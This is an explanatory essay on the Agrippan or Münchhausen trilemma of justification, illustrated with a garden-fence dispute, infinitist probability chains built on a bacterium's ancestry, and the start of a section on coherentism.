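# Can chains of reasons settle a dispute? The infinite regress of justification and the Agrippan trilemma

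## The argument that every reason needs a further reason

The Agrippan trilemma is an argument in epistemology, the part of philosophy that deals with knowledge and reasonable belief. It starts from the fact that anyone who gives a reason for a claim in a dispute may then have to give a reason for that reason, and so on. There are only three possible outcomes: the reasons go on for ever, they return to a claim already made, or the speaker stops at a claim without giving a reason for it. Sceptics since antiquity have argued that the original claim is unsupported in all three cases. The argument is named after Agrippa, a Greek philosopher none of whose writings survive. The fullest ancient account is in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* by Sextus Empiricus, a doctor and philosopher of the second or third century AD.

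A quarrel over a garden fence can end in any of the three ways. Colin tells his neighbour Ruth that her fence stands a metre inside his land. Ruth asks why she should believe that, and Colin shows her a plan of the two gardens from the year the houses were built. She asks why she should believe the plan, and he answers that a surveyor measured the ground for it. She asks why she should believe the surveyor.

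Colin may keep finding new answers. The surveyor used a steel tape, the maker had checked the tape against a standard, the standard came from a laboratory with a good record, and somebody reliable kept the record. Ruth can ask the same question about each answer, so Colin never reaches one that settles the dispute. He may instead say that the surveyor must have measured well because the surveyor's plan shows the boundary where it actually is, but then he is relying on the claim he set out to prove. Or he may say that qualified surveyors know how to measure a garden and refuse to argue further. If he can stop giving reasons there, Ruth can stop at the claim that the fence has always been in the right place.

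In this debate, a reason is a claim that someone offers to support another claim. A chain of reasons is a claim, a reason for it, a reason for that reason, and so on. Justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold. A true belief can lack justification. If Colin believes that the fence is on his land only because he dislikes Ruth, he may be right by luck. Ruth's questions therefore put in doubt whether Colin has any justification for his claim about the boundary, but they do not show that the claim is wrong.

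### The five modes

Sextus belonged to the Pyrrhonists, ancient sceptics who collected forms of argument they called modes. A mode would lead a person to suspend judgement, which means to consider a question and end up believing neither the claim nor its denial. Sextus credits five modes to "the later Sceptics", and the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius connects the same five with Agrippa. *Five Modes of Scepticism* (Sienkiewicz 2013) places these later sceptics somewhere between 100 BC and AD 200. Sextus argues against the "Dogmatist", his word for anyone who asserts how things are based on evidence and argument.

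- In the mode of disagreement, the sceptic points out that ordinary people and philosophers are in conflict over the matter and that nobody has been able to decide it.
- In the mode of regress, he points out that the proof on offer needs a further proof, and that one another, so that the Dogmatist has nowhere to begin.
- In the mode of relativity, he points out that a thing appears as it does in relation to the person judging and to whatever that person perceives along with it, which leaves its real nature open.
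- In the mode of hypothesis, he points out that the Dogmatist, driven back from reason to reason, has begun to assume something without proof.
- In the mode of circularity, he points out that the proof itself needs confirmation from the matter it was meant to establish.

Sextus then shows the modes working together. He argues that every disputed matter is either an object of the senses or an object of thought, and that philosophers disagree about which of these to trust. If the Dogmatist says nobody can decide the dispute, he has conceded that we must suspend judgement. If he says somebody can, the sceptic asks how. Suppose the matter is an object of the senses. If the Dogmatist supports it with another object of the senses, that one is under the same dispute and needs a further one, which starts a regress. If he supports it with an object of thought, that is disputed too and needs its own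 support. Using another object of thought also starts a regress, and using an object of the senses is circular, because the Dogmatist has then used thought to support the senses and the senses to support thought.

This circle runs between two kinds of thing, but not necessarily between two particular claims. An astronomer may use one observation to support a theory and the theory to support a different observation without repeating himself. Sextus can answer that his opponents disagree about whether objects of the senses deserve trust at all, so the second observation is as doubtful as the first. The charge of circularity would still not apply to a disputant who has never doubted the senses as a whole.

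The remaining option is to assume something without proof, and Sextus gives three arguments against it. First, a person who merely assumes a claim deserves no more credence than a person who assumes the opposite. Second, if the assumed claim is true, he makes it suspect by assuming what he should have proved, and if it is false, whatever he builds on it is unsound. Third, if assumptions helped towards a proof, he might as well assume the very thing in dispute and skip the argument. The first argument is the strongest in a quarrel, since Ruth can use it at once by assuming that the surveyor was careless. The point about suspicion is weaker, because a true claim does not become doubtful when somebody neglects to prove it.

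The modes of regress, hypothesis and circularity make up the trilemma. *Agrippan Pyrrhonism and the Challenge of Disagreement* (Machuca, 2015) argues that none of them can produce suspension of judgement alone, because a Dogmatist who meets only one of them can escape through the other two. In the separate mode of disagreement, Sextus has in mind a dispute that nobody has managed to decide. A mere difference of opinion does not oblige anyone to suspend judgement, since one side may be right. On the usual reading, the sceptic finds a claim to question in the disagreement, then uses the other three modes to block every attempt to settle the dispute.

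Scholars do not agree on whether the sceptic needs the disagreement. Jonathan Barnes, who published the best-known modern study of the modes in 1990, thought the sceptic does not. On his view, one can ask for the grounds of a belief that nobody disputes, and disagreement only reminds people that doubt is possible. Machuca objects that many epistemologists think nobody has to give a reason for a belief until it meets a real challenge, and the dissent of a competent, well-informed person is such a challenge. He adds that people often suspend judgement merely because the rival arguments seem equally good to them, without anyone mentioning a regress.

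Relativity fits least well with the other modes, and Barnes leaves it out of his reconstruction of how they combine. According to Vázquez (2019), in *The Systematic Use of the Five Modes for the Suspension of Judgement*, the philosopher Robert Fogelin groups it with disagreement as a mode that prompts the demand for justification. On this reading, relativity explains why disagreements keep arising, since different people perceive the same thing under different conditions. Sienkiewicz finds three separate modes of relativity in Sextus. He thinks only one of them is more than trivial, and he argues that this one is incompatible with the mode of disagreement. Such a clash might arise if a wine is sweet relative to one drinker and sour relative to another, because the drinkers have not contradicted each other and so have no dispute to settle.

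### The trilemma as a list of premises

Sextus describes moves in a conversation, but epistemologists today usually prefer numbered premises, which make it easier to see where someone might object. In terms of justification, the argument is as follows.

1. A belief has justification only if a chain of reasons gives it justification.
2. Every chain of reasons goes on for ever without repeating, or returns to a claim already in the chain, or stops at an unsupported claim.
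3. A chain that goes on for ever gives no justification.
4. A chain that goes in a circle gives no justification.
5. A chain that stops at an unsupported claim gives no justification.
6. Therefore no belief has justification.

The conclusion follows if the five premises are true. Premise 2 is hard to fault. Real chains often branch, because a claim may need two or three reasons together, but the premise then applies to each branch.

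Three well-known positions in epistemology each reject a different premise about what a chain can do. Infinitists hold that an endless, non-repeating chain of reasons can justify a belief, so they deny premise 3. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by supporting one another within a system, so they deny premise 4. Some coherentists prefer to reject premise 1 instead. Laurence BonJour, for example, held in 1985 that justification belongs primarily to whole systems of belief, and that a single belief is justified by being part of such a system. On that view, no chain has to carry justification from one belief to the next. Foundationalists hold that chains of reasons end in basic beliefs, which are justified without resting on another belief, so they deny premise 5. They must also deny premise 1 for basic beliefs, since no chain of reasons supports those.

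Michael Williams, another epistemologist, also attacks the idea behind premise 1, which he calls the "Prior Grounding" conception of justification. On this conception, a responsible person never holds a belief without adequate evidence that he could cite. Williams thinks that ordinary practice follows a "Default and Challenge" pattern instead, in which a person is entitled to a belief until there are definite reasons to think that he is not. Colin may therefore rely on his plan until Ruth produces, say, a second plan that shows something else. In Williams's view, he doesn't owe her a further reason merely because she asks "and why believe that?" or disagrees. Machuca replies on the sceptic's behalf that the philosophical and everyday conceptions of justification now conflict, and that Williams needs an impartial ground for preferring the everyday one. It is fair to demand this of a theory,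 but if Williams's theory is right, Colin is entitled to rely on his plan whether or not Williams can supply that ground.

Sextus was also after suspension of judgement, which is a state of mind, whereas the conclusion in line 6, "No belief has justification", is a thesis about beliefs. Vázquez sets out a version of the trilemma that ends with "you should suspend judgement", and he observes that it depends on a further rule that one ought to suspend judgement about any claim that rests on a regress, a circle or a bare assumption. Someone who rejects this rule can accept everything else and keep his opinions, but he then no longer treats asserting something as creating any duty to defend it.

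### Harmless and vicious regresses

An endless series is not a problem in itself, so premise 3 is less obvious than it may look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives an example from arithmetic. Every natural number has a successor, which is another natural number, so the numbers never run out. This regress is harmless, and few people worry about it.

A regress of the same form can also cause trouble when it concerns causes instead of reasons. If every event is caused by an earlier event, there must be infinitely many past events, which conflicts with the evidence that the past is finite. This objection rests on what we know about the past, and it would disappear if the past turned out to have no beginning and to have room for all those causes.

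A regress can also be vicious for reasons unrelated to how many things there are. Suppose Anne has no sugar and borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. In a finite line of borrowers, Anne's bag comes from the last person, who now has one fewer. In an endless line, Anne gains a bag without anyone losing one. Although each borrower can say who handed over the bag, no one can explain how there came to be a bag in the line at all.

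Some philosophers conclude from this that nothing in such a series could have the feature in question. Ricki Bliss, writing about chains in which each thing depends on another for its existence, draws the weaker conclusion that an endless series may explain each of its members and fail only to explain why it has any members. Whether this failure makes the series vicious depends on what one wanted to explain.

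The sugar story supports premise 3 only if justification works like the sugar, so that a reason can pass on to the next claim only the justification it has received. Peter Klein, a leading infinitist, denies that justification works this way. A sceptic who relies on premise 3 therefore needs an argument about how justification moves along a chain, and pointing out that the chain is endless is not enough.

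### Aristotle's version and Albert's

The three options are older than Agrippa. Aristotle considers them in *Posterior Analytics*, written in the fourth century BC, when he discusses demonstration, his term for the kind of proof that yields scientific understanding. In the third chapter, he introduces two groups of opponents who both assume that demonstration is the only route to knowledge. One group infers that there is no knowledge, since every demonstration would need another before it. The other thinks that everything can be demonstrated, because demonstrations can go in a circle.

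Aristotle rejects circular reasoning because the premises of a demonstration must be prior to the conclusion and better known than it, and a claim in a circle would have to be both prior and posterior to itself. He also rejects the endless chain, agreeing with the first party that nobody can go through infinitely many things. Duncombe (2023), in *Infinite Regress Arguments as per impossibile Arguments in Aristotle*, asks why Aristotle should think so, given that he accepted endless series in time, in number and in the division of lengths. Duncombe answers that, for Aristotle, to understand something is to come to rest at the end of a process of thought, which is impossible if the process has no end. If Duncombe is right, Aristotle's case against the endless chain depends on a claim about psychology, and someone who thinks of understanding differently need not accept the argument.

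Aristotle concludes by elimination that some premises are known without demonstration. He assumes that there is knowledge and argues that it cannot come from an endless chain or a circle, so the chain must end in something that needs no proof. The sceptics needed only to drop the assumption that there is knowledge. Without it, the same reasoning makes the starting points look like claims for which nobody has given a reason.

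The argument is also commonly called the Münchhausen trilemma, a name that comes from the German philosopher Hans Albert, who set out his version in 1968 in his *Treatise on Critical Reason*. The name refers to Baron Münchhausen, the teller of tall stories who claimed to have pulled himself and his horse out of a bog by his own pigtail. According to *Hans Albert, Münchhausenovo trilema a bootstrapová racionalita* (Havlík, 2025), Albert argued that anyone who demands a justification for everything must also demand one for the claims used as justifications. This leaves three options. The first is an endless regress, which is impossible to carry out and so provides no secure foundation. The second is a logical circle, which provides none either. The third is to break off the search, which is always possible but suspends the demand for justification at an arbitrary point. Albert regarded this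 as a form of dogmatism, whatever the point.

Albert had a narrower aim than Sextus. He wanted to show that no one can have a secure foundation for knowledge, and he concluded that people should stop looking for one and expose all their opinions to criticism, knowing that any of them may be mistaken. His contemporary Karl-Otto Apel objected that criticism requires rules of argument, which the critic must already accept, so the demand for justification applies again to those rules. Albert thought Apel was attempting Baron Münchhausen's trick of pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

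Havlík raises a different doubt, about whether the trilemma really has three options. A regress may run in a straight line or loop back on itself, and he asks what could guarantee that a seemingly straight one never loops back. On his account there are really two options, continuing the chain or breaking it off. This is reasonable as a classification, but the three-way division is still useful because infinitists and coherentists give quite different accounts of how a chain without an end could justify anything.

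### Does the sceptic refute himself?

If no belief is justified, then belief in premises 1 to 5 isn't justified either. The sceptic therefore appears to face a dilemma. He can exempt his own premises, but then some beliefs escape the trilemma, or he can admit that they are as unjustified as every other belief, but then nobody has a reason to accept his conclusion.

The usual reply is that the premises are the opponent's, not the sceptic's. Machuca describes the arguments in Sextus as *ad hominem*, meaning that they start from what the opponent already accepts. This reading has support, since some ancient Dogmatists explicitly ruled out endless and circular justification, as Aristotle did, and some dismissed bare assertion because anybody can assert the opposite. Sextus also warns at the start of his book that he is only reporting how things appear to him at the time. Vázquez adds that a person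 in a conversation can put forward an argument without believing its premises, because what matters is whether the other person believes them. A barrister, for example, can show that a witness's statements contradict one another without believing any of them.

This answers the charge as far as the argument with the Dogmatist goes, but it doesn't explain why the sceptic himself would suspend judgement, as he is supposed to. Machuca suggests that the sceptic was once a Dogmatist and that the old standards still influence him. A circular argument seems unacceptable to him much as a wrong note sounds wrong to a trained musician, and he finds that he has suspended judgement without having concluded that he ought to.

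Sienkiewicz thinks that scholars have confused two questions, how a mode could bring a Dogmatist to suspend judgement and how it could bring a sceptic to do so. A Dogmatist may rely on theoretical beliefs, such as the belief that circular proofs prove nothing, but a sceptic has none. In Sienkiewicz's view, the sceptic can only use his skill of opposing any argument with another of equal force, and he suspends judgement because the two balance. He can use each mode this way, but he cannot combine the modes to block every way of justifying a claim, because every way of combining them that Sienkiewicz examines depends on theoretical assumptions.

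If Sienkiewicz is right, the numbered argument above is directed at Dogmatists, who include most people who find its premises plausible. The charge of self-refutation does not help them, because anyone who accepts the five premises and sees that together they undermine all his beliefs, including the premises themselves, has a problem in his own opinions, no matter who pointed it out.

He can avoid the problem by giving up a premise, and there are grounds for thinking the premises are optional. Machuca reports Klein's observation that the sceptic takes his objections to regress and circularity from Aristotle's foundationalism, which infinitists and coherentists do not share. Machuca also discusses Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and Jonathan Weinberg, who claimed in 2003 that the intuitions behind sceptical arguments vary with a person's culture and education. But their study dealt with doubts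 about the external world, and they said only that its conclusions might extend to the Agrippan argument.

Machuca answers Klein by returning to disagreement. Foundationalists, coherentists and infinitists are equally able and know the same arguments, yet they have not convinced one another, so he asks why anyone should side with one of them. He accepts that the sceptic cannot use the trilemma here without begging the question. The remaining challenge depends on a separate principle, that a dispute among equals should make everyone in it less confident. Philosophers disagree about this principle too, and quite a few hold that a person may often keep their belief despite such a dispute.

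### What it means to settle a dispute

Colin and Ruth can still end their quarrel. Whether argument can settle it depends on which of three meanings of "settle" we use.

A verdict is a decision that ends a dispute in practice, whether or not it is correct. Suppose Colin goes to court, loses, and then loses every appeal the law allows. The ruling is now final because no further appeal exists, so the fence stays. The judges in the last court may still be as wrong about the old boundary as the judges in the first. The law has stopped the chain of appeals at a fixed point, much as a Dogmatist stops a chain of reasons. This is acceptable in a court because the two households need to know where the fence goes.

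A compromise can have a similar effect without a judge. In *Splitting a Difference of Opinion*, Van Laar and Krabbe (2016) discuss people who cannot resolve a conflict over the merits of a proposed action and negotiate a settlement instead. Colin and Ruth could end their dispute in practice by moving the fence half a metre, without either of them changing their mind about the boundary.

A dispute reaches rational resolution when the reasons given oblige every party to accept the same answer. Students of argument sometimes take this as the purpose of arguing. *Investigations and the Critical Discussion Model* (2006) describes pragma-dialectics, a theory of argumentation that goes back to Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, as dealing with argument "aimed at the rational resolution of a difference of opinion". Actual agreement only requires that the parties come to hold the same view, whatever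 the cause. Colin may agree with Ruth because he is tired of the quarrel, even though the reasons given have not resolved it. He may also continue to disagree after the reasons oblige him to accept her view.

The trilemma threatens only rational resolution. If its premises are true, no reasons oblige anybody to accept anything, but courts can still give rulings and people can still change their minds. Answering the trilemma would not guarantee rational resolution either. Suppose foundationalists are right and memories can be basic beliefs. Colin remembers his father pacing out the boundary on one side of the pear tree, and Ruth remembers her father planting a hedge along the boundary on the other side. Both may then have justified beliefs about where the boundary runs, but those beliefs conflict, and to resolve the dispute they would need a reason that both have to accept.

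## An endless chain of reasons: the ancestry of a bacterium

Infinitists deny premise 3 of the trilemma, that an endless chain of reasons gives no justification. Few philosophers have taken this position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* names only one possible defender before the late twentieth century, the American philosopher Charles Peirce, and scholars disagree about whether he held the view. Serious interest began in 1998, when Peter Klein published the first of a series of articles defending it.

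### Klein's two principles

Klein starts from two principles. The principle of avoiding circularity forbids a claim from appearing among the reasons for itself, however far back. The principle of avoiding arbitrariness requires that a person with a justification for a claim have a reason available for it, a further reason for that reason, and so on. Together, the principles seem to require a chain of reasons that never ends and never returns to an earlier claim. In *Finite Reasons Without Foundations* (2014), Ted Poston accepts both principles but denies that they lead to a regress, because he thinks that what counts as a reason for a claim depends on the context.

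The principle of avoiding arbitrariness is the more controversial of the two, since every foundationalist rejects it. Klein defends it by imagining further questions. Suppose Colin stops at the claim that qualified surveyors measure accurately, and says that claims of this kind need no reason. Ruth asks whether claims of this kind are likely to be true. If Colin says no or has no opinion, he should not rely on one. If he says yes, he has given a reason for the claim he meant to stop at, and the chain has continued.

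This works well against someone who wants to stop answering in an argument, but less well against someone who says that a belief can be reasonable to hold even if its owner cannot defend it. In *Arbitrary Foundations?*, Engelsma distinguishes these targets as dialectical and epistemic foundationalism. He takes a belief or assertion to be arbitrary, in Klein's sense, if it lacks a reason that is both objectively and subjectively available, which roughly means a good reason that the person can call on. Klein himself uses the word more loosely. *On Peter Klein’s Concept of Arbitrariness* lists passages in which he applies it to reasons, beliefs, assertions, propositions and suppositions.

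Klein holds that for a claim to be justified for a person, an endless series of reasons must be available to him, but he need not recite it. For his belief in the claim to be justified, he must also have gone through as much of the series as the context requires. Colin may need two reasons when he talks to Ruth over the fence and six when he talks to her solicitor. He may never have wondered whether the surveyor's tape stretched in the heat, but a reason for thinking that it did not may still be available to him. Klein accepts that people always stop somewhere, and gives ordinary causes: "We get tired. We have to eat. We have satisfied the enquirers. We die."

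In Klein's view, justification emerges from the series of reasons as a whole rather than passing from one reason to the next. He also holds that giving a reason can improve a belief's standing before anyone has supported the reason itself. *Arguments All the Way Down* (Deutsch, 2023) applies a version of this view to philosophers who deny that they use intuitions as evidence. These philosophers must explain what supports the premises of their arguments, and Deutsch proposes an infinitist answer. But Klein's two claims do not specify how much support a belief gets from an endless chain or how that support arises.

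### The bacterium and its mothers

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) answer this in *Fading Foundations*. They assume that a reason usually makes a claim more probable without proving it, and calculate what happens when every reason in an endless chain is of that sort.

Their example is a bacterium called Barbara. Bacteria reproduce asexually, so each has a single parent, its "mother". Researchers want to know whether Barbara has a certain trait. Experiments have shown that a bacterium has the trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it, and with probability 0.04 if its mother did not. So the mother's having the trait is a good reason to believe that Barbara has it. The reason to believe that the mother had it is that the grandmother did, and so on back through the generations.

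Let a be the probability of a claim if the reason for it is true, and b the probability of the claim if the reason is false. Barbara can have the trait in either case, so we add the two cases together, each weighted by how probable it is:

P(claim) = a × P(reason) + b × (1 − P(reason))

This is the rule of total probability. Collecting the terms gives:

P(claim) = b + (a − b) × P(reason)

We do not know P(reason), but the reason is itself a claim with a reason behind it, so the same equation applies to it. Substituting once gives:

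P(claim) = b + b(a − b) + (a − b)² × P(second reason)

After n steps back, the equation is:

P(claim) = b + b(a − b) + b(a − b)² + … + b(a − b)ⁿ⁻¹ + (a − b)ⁿ × P(nth reason)

The only unknown is now in the last term. Since a − b is less than 1, its powers shrink towards zero, and the last term shrinks with them because no probability is greater than 1. The other terms form a geometric series, in which each term is the one before it multiplied by a − b. If the chain has no end, they add up to:

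P(claim) = b / (1 − a + b)

For Barbara this is 0.04 / 0.05, or 0.8. The reason is easier to see in a large population in which 80 per cent of the bacteria have the trait. In the next generation, 1 per cent of the offspring of bacteria with the trait lack it, which is 0.8 per cent of the whole population. Of the offspring of bacteria without the trait, 4 per cent have it, which is also 0.8 per cent. The losses and gains cancel, so the proportion stays at 80 per cent. A population that starts at any other proportion moves towards this one.

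The influence of the far end of the chain is (a − b)ⁿ, which here is 0.95ⁿ. The table shows the probability that Barbara has the trait if her ancestor n generations back had it, and if that ancestor did not.

| Steps back | Ancestor had the trait | Ancestor lacked it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
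| 100 | 0.801 | 0.795 | 0.006 |

Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations". Klein and Jeremy Fantl, both infinitists, have written that a belief becomes better justified as its chain of reasons grows longer. The second column of the table is a counterexample, because the claim about the bacterium becomes less probable as the chain grows. A longer chain guarantees only that the probability depends less on what one assumes about the far end.

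A real bacterium has a finite line of ancestors, since bacteria evolved from earlier forms of life, which came from lifeless matter. This makes no practical difference to the result, because an ancestor a hundred generations back has almost no influence on it.

If a and b vary from step to step, the influence of the far end is the product of all the differences a − b along the chain, and this usually falls to zero too. It does not if the reasons get close to proofs quickly enough as one goes back. In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, the far end keeps half its influence however long the chain becomes. In the extreme case, each claim is true exactly when its reason is true, so a is 1, b is 0, and the far end keeps all its influence. The first claim is then exactly as probable as the last.

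### The dispute between Lewis and Reichenbach

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis thought that an endless chain of this kind was impossible. In *Mind and the World-Order* (1929) he argued that knowledge of nature is only probable, but that a judgement of probability must ultimately rest on something certain. He calculated the probability of a claim by multiplying the probability of the claim given its reason by the probability of the reason. If each step has a probability of 0.99, the product is about 0.37 after 100 steps and about 0.00004 after 1,000. In an endless chain it is zero, whatever the claim. Lewis thought this absurd and concluded that the chain must stop at a certainty.

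His multiplication ignores the chance that the claim is true although the reason for it is false, which amounts to setting b to zero. Every term in the long equation then vanishes except the last, which becomes aⁿ × P(nth reason) and approaches zero as n grows. For the bacteria, b = 0 would mean that the trait can be inherited but can never appear afresh. One per cent of the offspring of carriers would lack it in each generation, so the trait would die out.

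Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, disputed Lewis's claim from 1930 until the early 1950s. He compared knowledge to a net of probabilities that hangs from nothing. When Bertrand Russell made the same mistake as Lewis in a 1948 book, Reichenbach wrote to him about the missing term, and Russell admitted the error within a month. But Lewis replied in 1952 that even with the missing term, he doubted the probabilities would converge on anything other than zero, and he asked for a proof. Reichenbach died the next year and seems never to have given one. The formula b / (1 − a + b) meets Lewis's challenge because its value is above zero whenever b is.

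Dennis Dieks has suggested that Lewis may have had in mind only those chains in which the missing term can be ignored. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that Lewis never said so, though he had many chances to. Such chains do exist. Suppose a painting passes from owner to owner, with a 1 per cent chance at each sale that somebody swaps it for a copy. If the seller does not have the original, the buyer cannot get it from him, so b is zero. The probability that the latest owner has the original falls with every sale, as Lewis thought, and always depends on whether the first owner had it. Reichenbach was right that probabilities need not rest on a certainty, but whether a particular chain needs one depends on b.

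Infinitists need not be as relaxed about certainty as Reichenbach. Klein (2005) argues in *Infinitism’s Take on Justification, Knowledge, Certainty and Skepticism* that infinitism is compatible with theories on which knowledge requires certainty.

### Two biologists who disagree

Suppose that two biologists, Priya and Tom, disagree about whether Barbara has the trait. Priya is sure that an ancestor 100 generations back had it, and Tom is sure that the ancestor did not. They accept the same experiments, so both set a at 0.99 and b at 0.04. Priya's probability for Barbara is then 0.801 and Tom's is 0.795, so their disagreement about the ancestor makes almost no difference. If the ancestor were only ten generations back, their probabilities would be 0.92 and 0.32, and they might be unable to resolve the dispute because nobody can now examine the ancestor.

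Priya and Tom start from opposite assumptions, but the reasons they share commit them to almost the same answer. This is a reply to a sceptic who uses the trilemma to argue that reasons can never bring together two people who start from different unsupported assumptions.

Now suppose that both are sure the ancestor had the trait but they disagree about b. Tom thinks the trait rarely appears afresh and sets b at 0.01. For an endless chain, his formula gives 0.01 / 0.02, or 0.5, against Priya's 0.8. A longer chain makes this disagreement worse. If the ancestor is ten generations back, Priya's probability is 0.92 and Tom's is 0.91. At 100 generations, Priya's is 0.80 and Tom's is 0.57. The gap grows because their shared assumption about the ancestor matters less with each generation, while their different values of b apply at every step.

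Small disagreements can matter in this way. If a is between 0.98 and 0.99 and b is between 0.03 and 0.05, the limit can be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.83. The limit depends only on the ratio of the chance of losing the trait, 1 − a, to the chance of gaining it, b. When both chances are small, changing either by one percentage point changes the ratio substantially.

Priya and Tom can deal with this by taking 1,000 bacteria whose mothers lacked the trait and counting how many have it. About 40 would support Priya, and about 10 would support Tom. For Colin and Ruth, b might be the probability that the plan of the gardens is right if the surveyor was careless. Colin might say 0.6, because even a careless surveyor can find a straight boundary, and Ruth might say 0.1, but they don't have 1,000 similar plans to count.

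### Finite minds

The oldest objection to endless chains is that nobody can get through one. Klein tries to answer it by distinguishing between having reasons available and having gone through them. Michael Bergmann thinks this distinction leaves Klein with a dilemma. If a belief can justify another only when a further belief justifies it, then anyone with a justified belief must have infinitely many beliefs. If an unjustified belief can justify another, Klein has accepted unjustified foundations, which he set out to avoid.

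Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that a person can stop at a belief because its probability no longer makes much difference to the probability of the original claim. He does not need to know how probable that last belief is. He can calculate the claim's probability twice, with the last belief's probability set to 1 and then to 0, and the true figure must lie between the two results. If they are close enough for his purposes, he can stop. The number of steps this takes depends on a and b. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.45, four steps are enough to place the probability between 0.84 and 0.91. With Barbara's figures, it could still be anywhere between 0.74 and 0.82 after fifty steps. Someone who cannot keep track of fifty reasons must accept a wider range.

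Jeremy Gwiazda objects that working out a limit is not the same as giving reasons. Adam Podlaskowski and Joshua Smith illustrate the point with the example of Carl, who is brilliant at calculating probabilities but cannot understand some of the reasons they apply to. Carl can calculate the right probability for a claim and still have no justification for believing it. Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree about Carl. They hold that judging what a reason is worth involves some calculation, but they don't claim that the calculation is enough.

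Atkinson and Peijnenburg's reply to the objection is convincing, but it supports less than Klein wants. A person who stops after fifty steps relies on limits that hold whatever reasons come next, even if there are none. The chain therefore does not have to be endless, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept that a chain with an end can justify a belief. Klein's principle against arbitrariness still requires endless reasons to be available.

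Infinitists have also had trouble finding an actual example of an endless chain of reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the complaint that no ordinary context calls for more than about ten reasons, so we never see enough of a chain to tell whether it would go on forever. The philosopher John Turri has given an example of an endless chain that is readily available, but he is a foundationalist and his example is compatible with foundationalism. Barbara's ancestry shows how an endless chain would behave, but it doesn't show that anyone has an endless chain of reasons.

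### An endless chain for each side

A different objection is that endless chains are too easy to make. In 1980, John Post gave a method for making them. Suppose Colin wants to show that the fence is on his land. He offers as a reason "It rained on Tuesday, and if it rained on Tuesday, the fence is on my land", which entails his claim. His reason for that is "The pear tree is in flower, and if the pear tree is in flower, then" followed by the whole of the first reason. He can continue for ever, using a new fact each time. Ruth can do the same for "the fence is not on Colin's land". If an endless chain were enough for justification, both would be justified in their beliefs.

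Colin's first reason is a cheat, because it is equivalent to "It rained on Tuesday, and the fence is on my land". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes infinitists as ruling out any reason that is equivalent to an "and" statement with the disputed claim as one of its parts. That rule would exclude both chains, but applied strictly it would also exclude every deductive argument, because any premise that entails a claim is equivalent to the same premise with the claim added. For example, "All the gardens in the street are ten metres wide" entails "Colin's garden is ten metres wide", so adding the second statement to the first changes nothing.

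Klein relies on availability instead, and argues that a proper account of it will show that the two chains are not both available, except in cases of paradox. Scott Aikin, another infinitist, allows some beliefs to have support that does not come from other beliefs. Andrew Cling has pointed out that any such addition is risky, because whatever distinguishes the good chain from the bad one might justify the belief without an endless chain.

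Atkinson and Peijnenburg think the objection succeeds against chains in which each reason entails the next claim, but fails against chains of probabilities. One reason it fails there is that the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1. Figures that give Barbara a 0.8 chance of having the trait also give her a 0.2 chance of lacking it, so the same figures can't support both sides. But someone who wants the opposite answer can invent different figures, with a lower b, and build an equally endless chain on them. Choosing between the two chains then depends on where the figures come from.

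### Reasons for the probabilities

Foundationalists have long asked where the support in an endless chain could come from. Jonathan Dancy argues that inferring one claim from another shows only that the first is justified if the second is, so an endless series of such inferences would never show that any claim is justified outright. The story of Anne's borrowed sugar raises the same difficulty.

In Barbara's case, support enters at every step. Each b is the chance that a claim is true even if the reason for it is false, and these chances add up. It is as though each neighbour in the line sometimes bought her own bag of sugar, which would explain how Anne comes to have one even if the line never ends.

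But a and b are also claims about the world, so a sceptic can ask for reasons for them. Nicholas Rescher raises a related objection. The probability of a claim given its reason is usually defined as the probability that both are true, divided by the probability that the reason is true. So we need the probability of the reason to find a, although the chain was supposed to let us do without it. Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that one can take probabilities like a and b as basic, as Rudolf Carnap and Karl Popper did. In a laboratory, one can also estimate them by counting. They admit that somebody could tell a fairy tale about a magic power that passes from mother to daughter with the same probabilities as Barbara's trait. The arithmetic would be the same, but only the bacteria have been observed.

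A foundationalist will say that these observations serve as basic beliefs. Atkinson and Peijnenburg do not object much to this kind of foundationalism. They insist only that a and b are statements about what to expect if something else is the case, whereas a traditional basic belief is an unconditional claim that something is the case. They add that a and b can have their own chains of reasons, and that the influence of the foundations fades in a branching network as it does in a single line. They do not claim to refute a sceptic who doubts all observation.

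The foundationalist has the stronger argument here. Barbara and all her ancestors have the same 0.8 probability of having the trait, because each has an endless line of ancestors. The figure is how common the trait becomes in the long run, given a and b, so it does not distinguish Barbara from her mother. A biologist who knew how common the trait was could give that as a single reason and leave out the ancestors. If Tom thinks the laboratory miscounted the bacteria that gained the trait, Priya will have to defend the count, and adding another hundred generations of ancestors will not help.

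## Reasons that support each other: two witnesses who agree

Coherentists think mutual support among the beliefs in a system is different from arguing in a circle. They don't defend Colin's argument that the surveyor must have measured well because the plan is right.

### Circles and systems

A circle with more steps than Colin's is harder to notice but no better. BonJour avoids circles because, on his view, justification belongs first to the whole system, and no single belief has to come before the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives an example of claims that fit together. Suppose the police learn that John was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and that he deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. None of these claims follows logically from the other two, but each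 is more probable if the other two are true. The police consider all three together and ask how well they fit, so they do not have to argue from the gun to the money and back to the gun.

For BonJour, a system is more coherent if its beliefs are consistent and have many strong connections, and less coherent if it falls into unrelated parts or contains unexplained anomalies. He did not say how to weigh these features, and simpler tests have problems too. C. I. Lewis called a set of statements "congruent" if each is more probable given all the rest. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, gives a counterexample. Imagine a town where all the students and nobody else like parties, all the people in their eighties and nobody else watch birds, and hardly any students are in their eighties. A murder suspect is said to be a student, to like parties, to be in his eighties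 and to watch birds. The description passes Lewis's test because being a student and liking parties guarantee each other, as do being in his eighties and watching birds, yet the two pairs hardly fit together.

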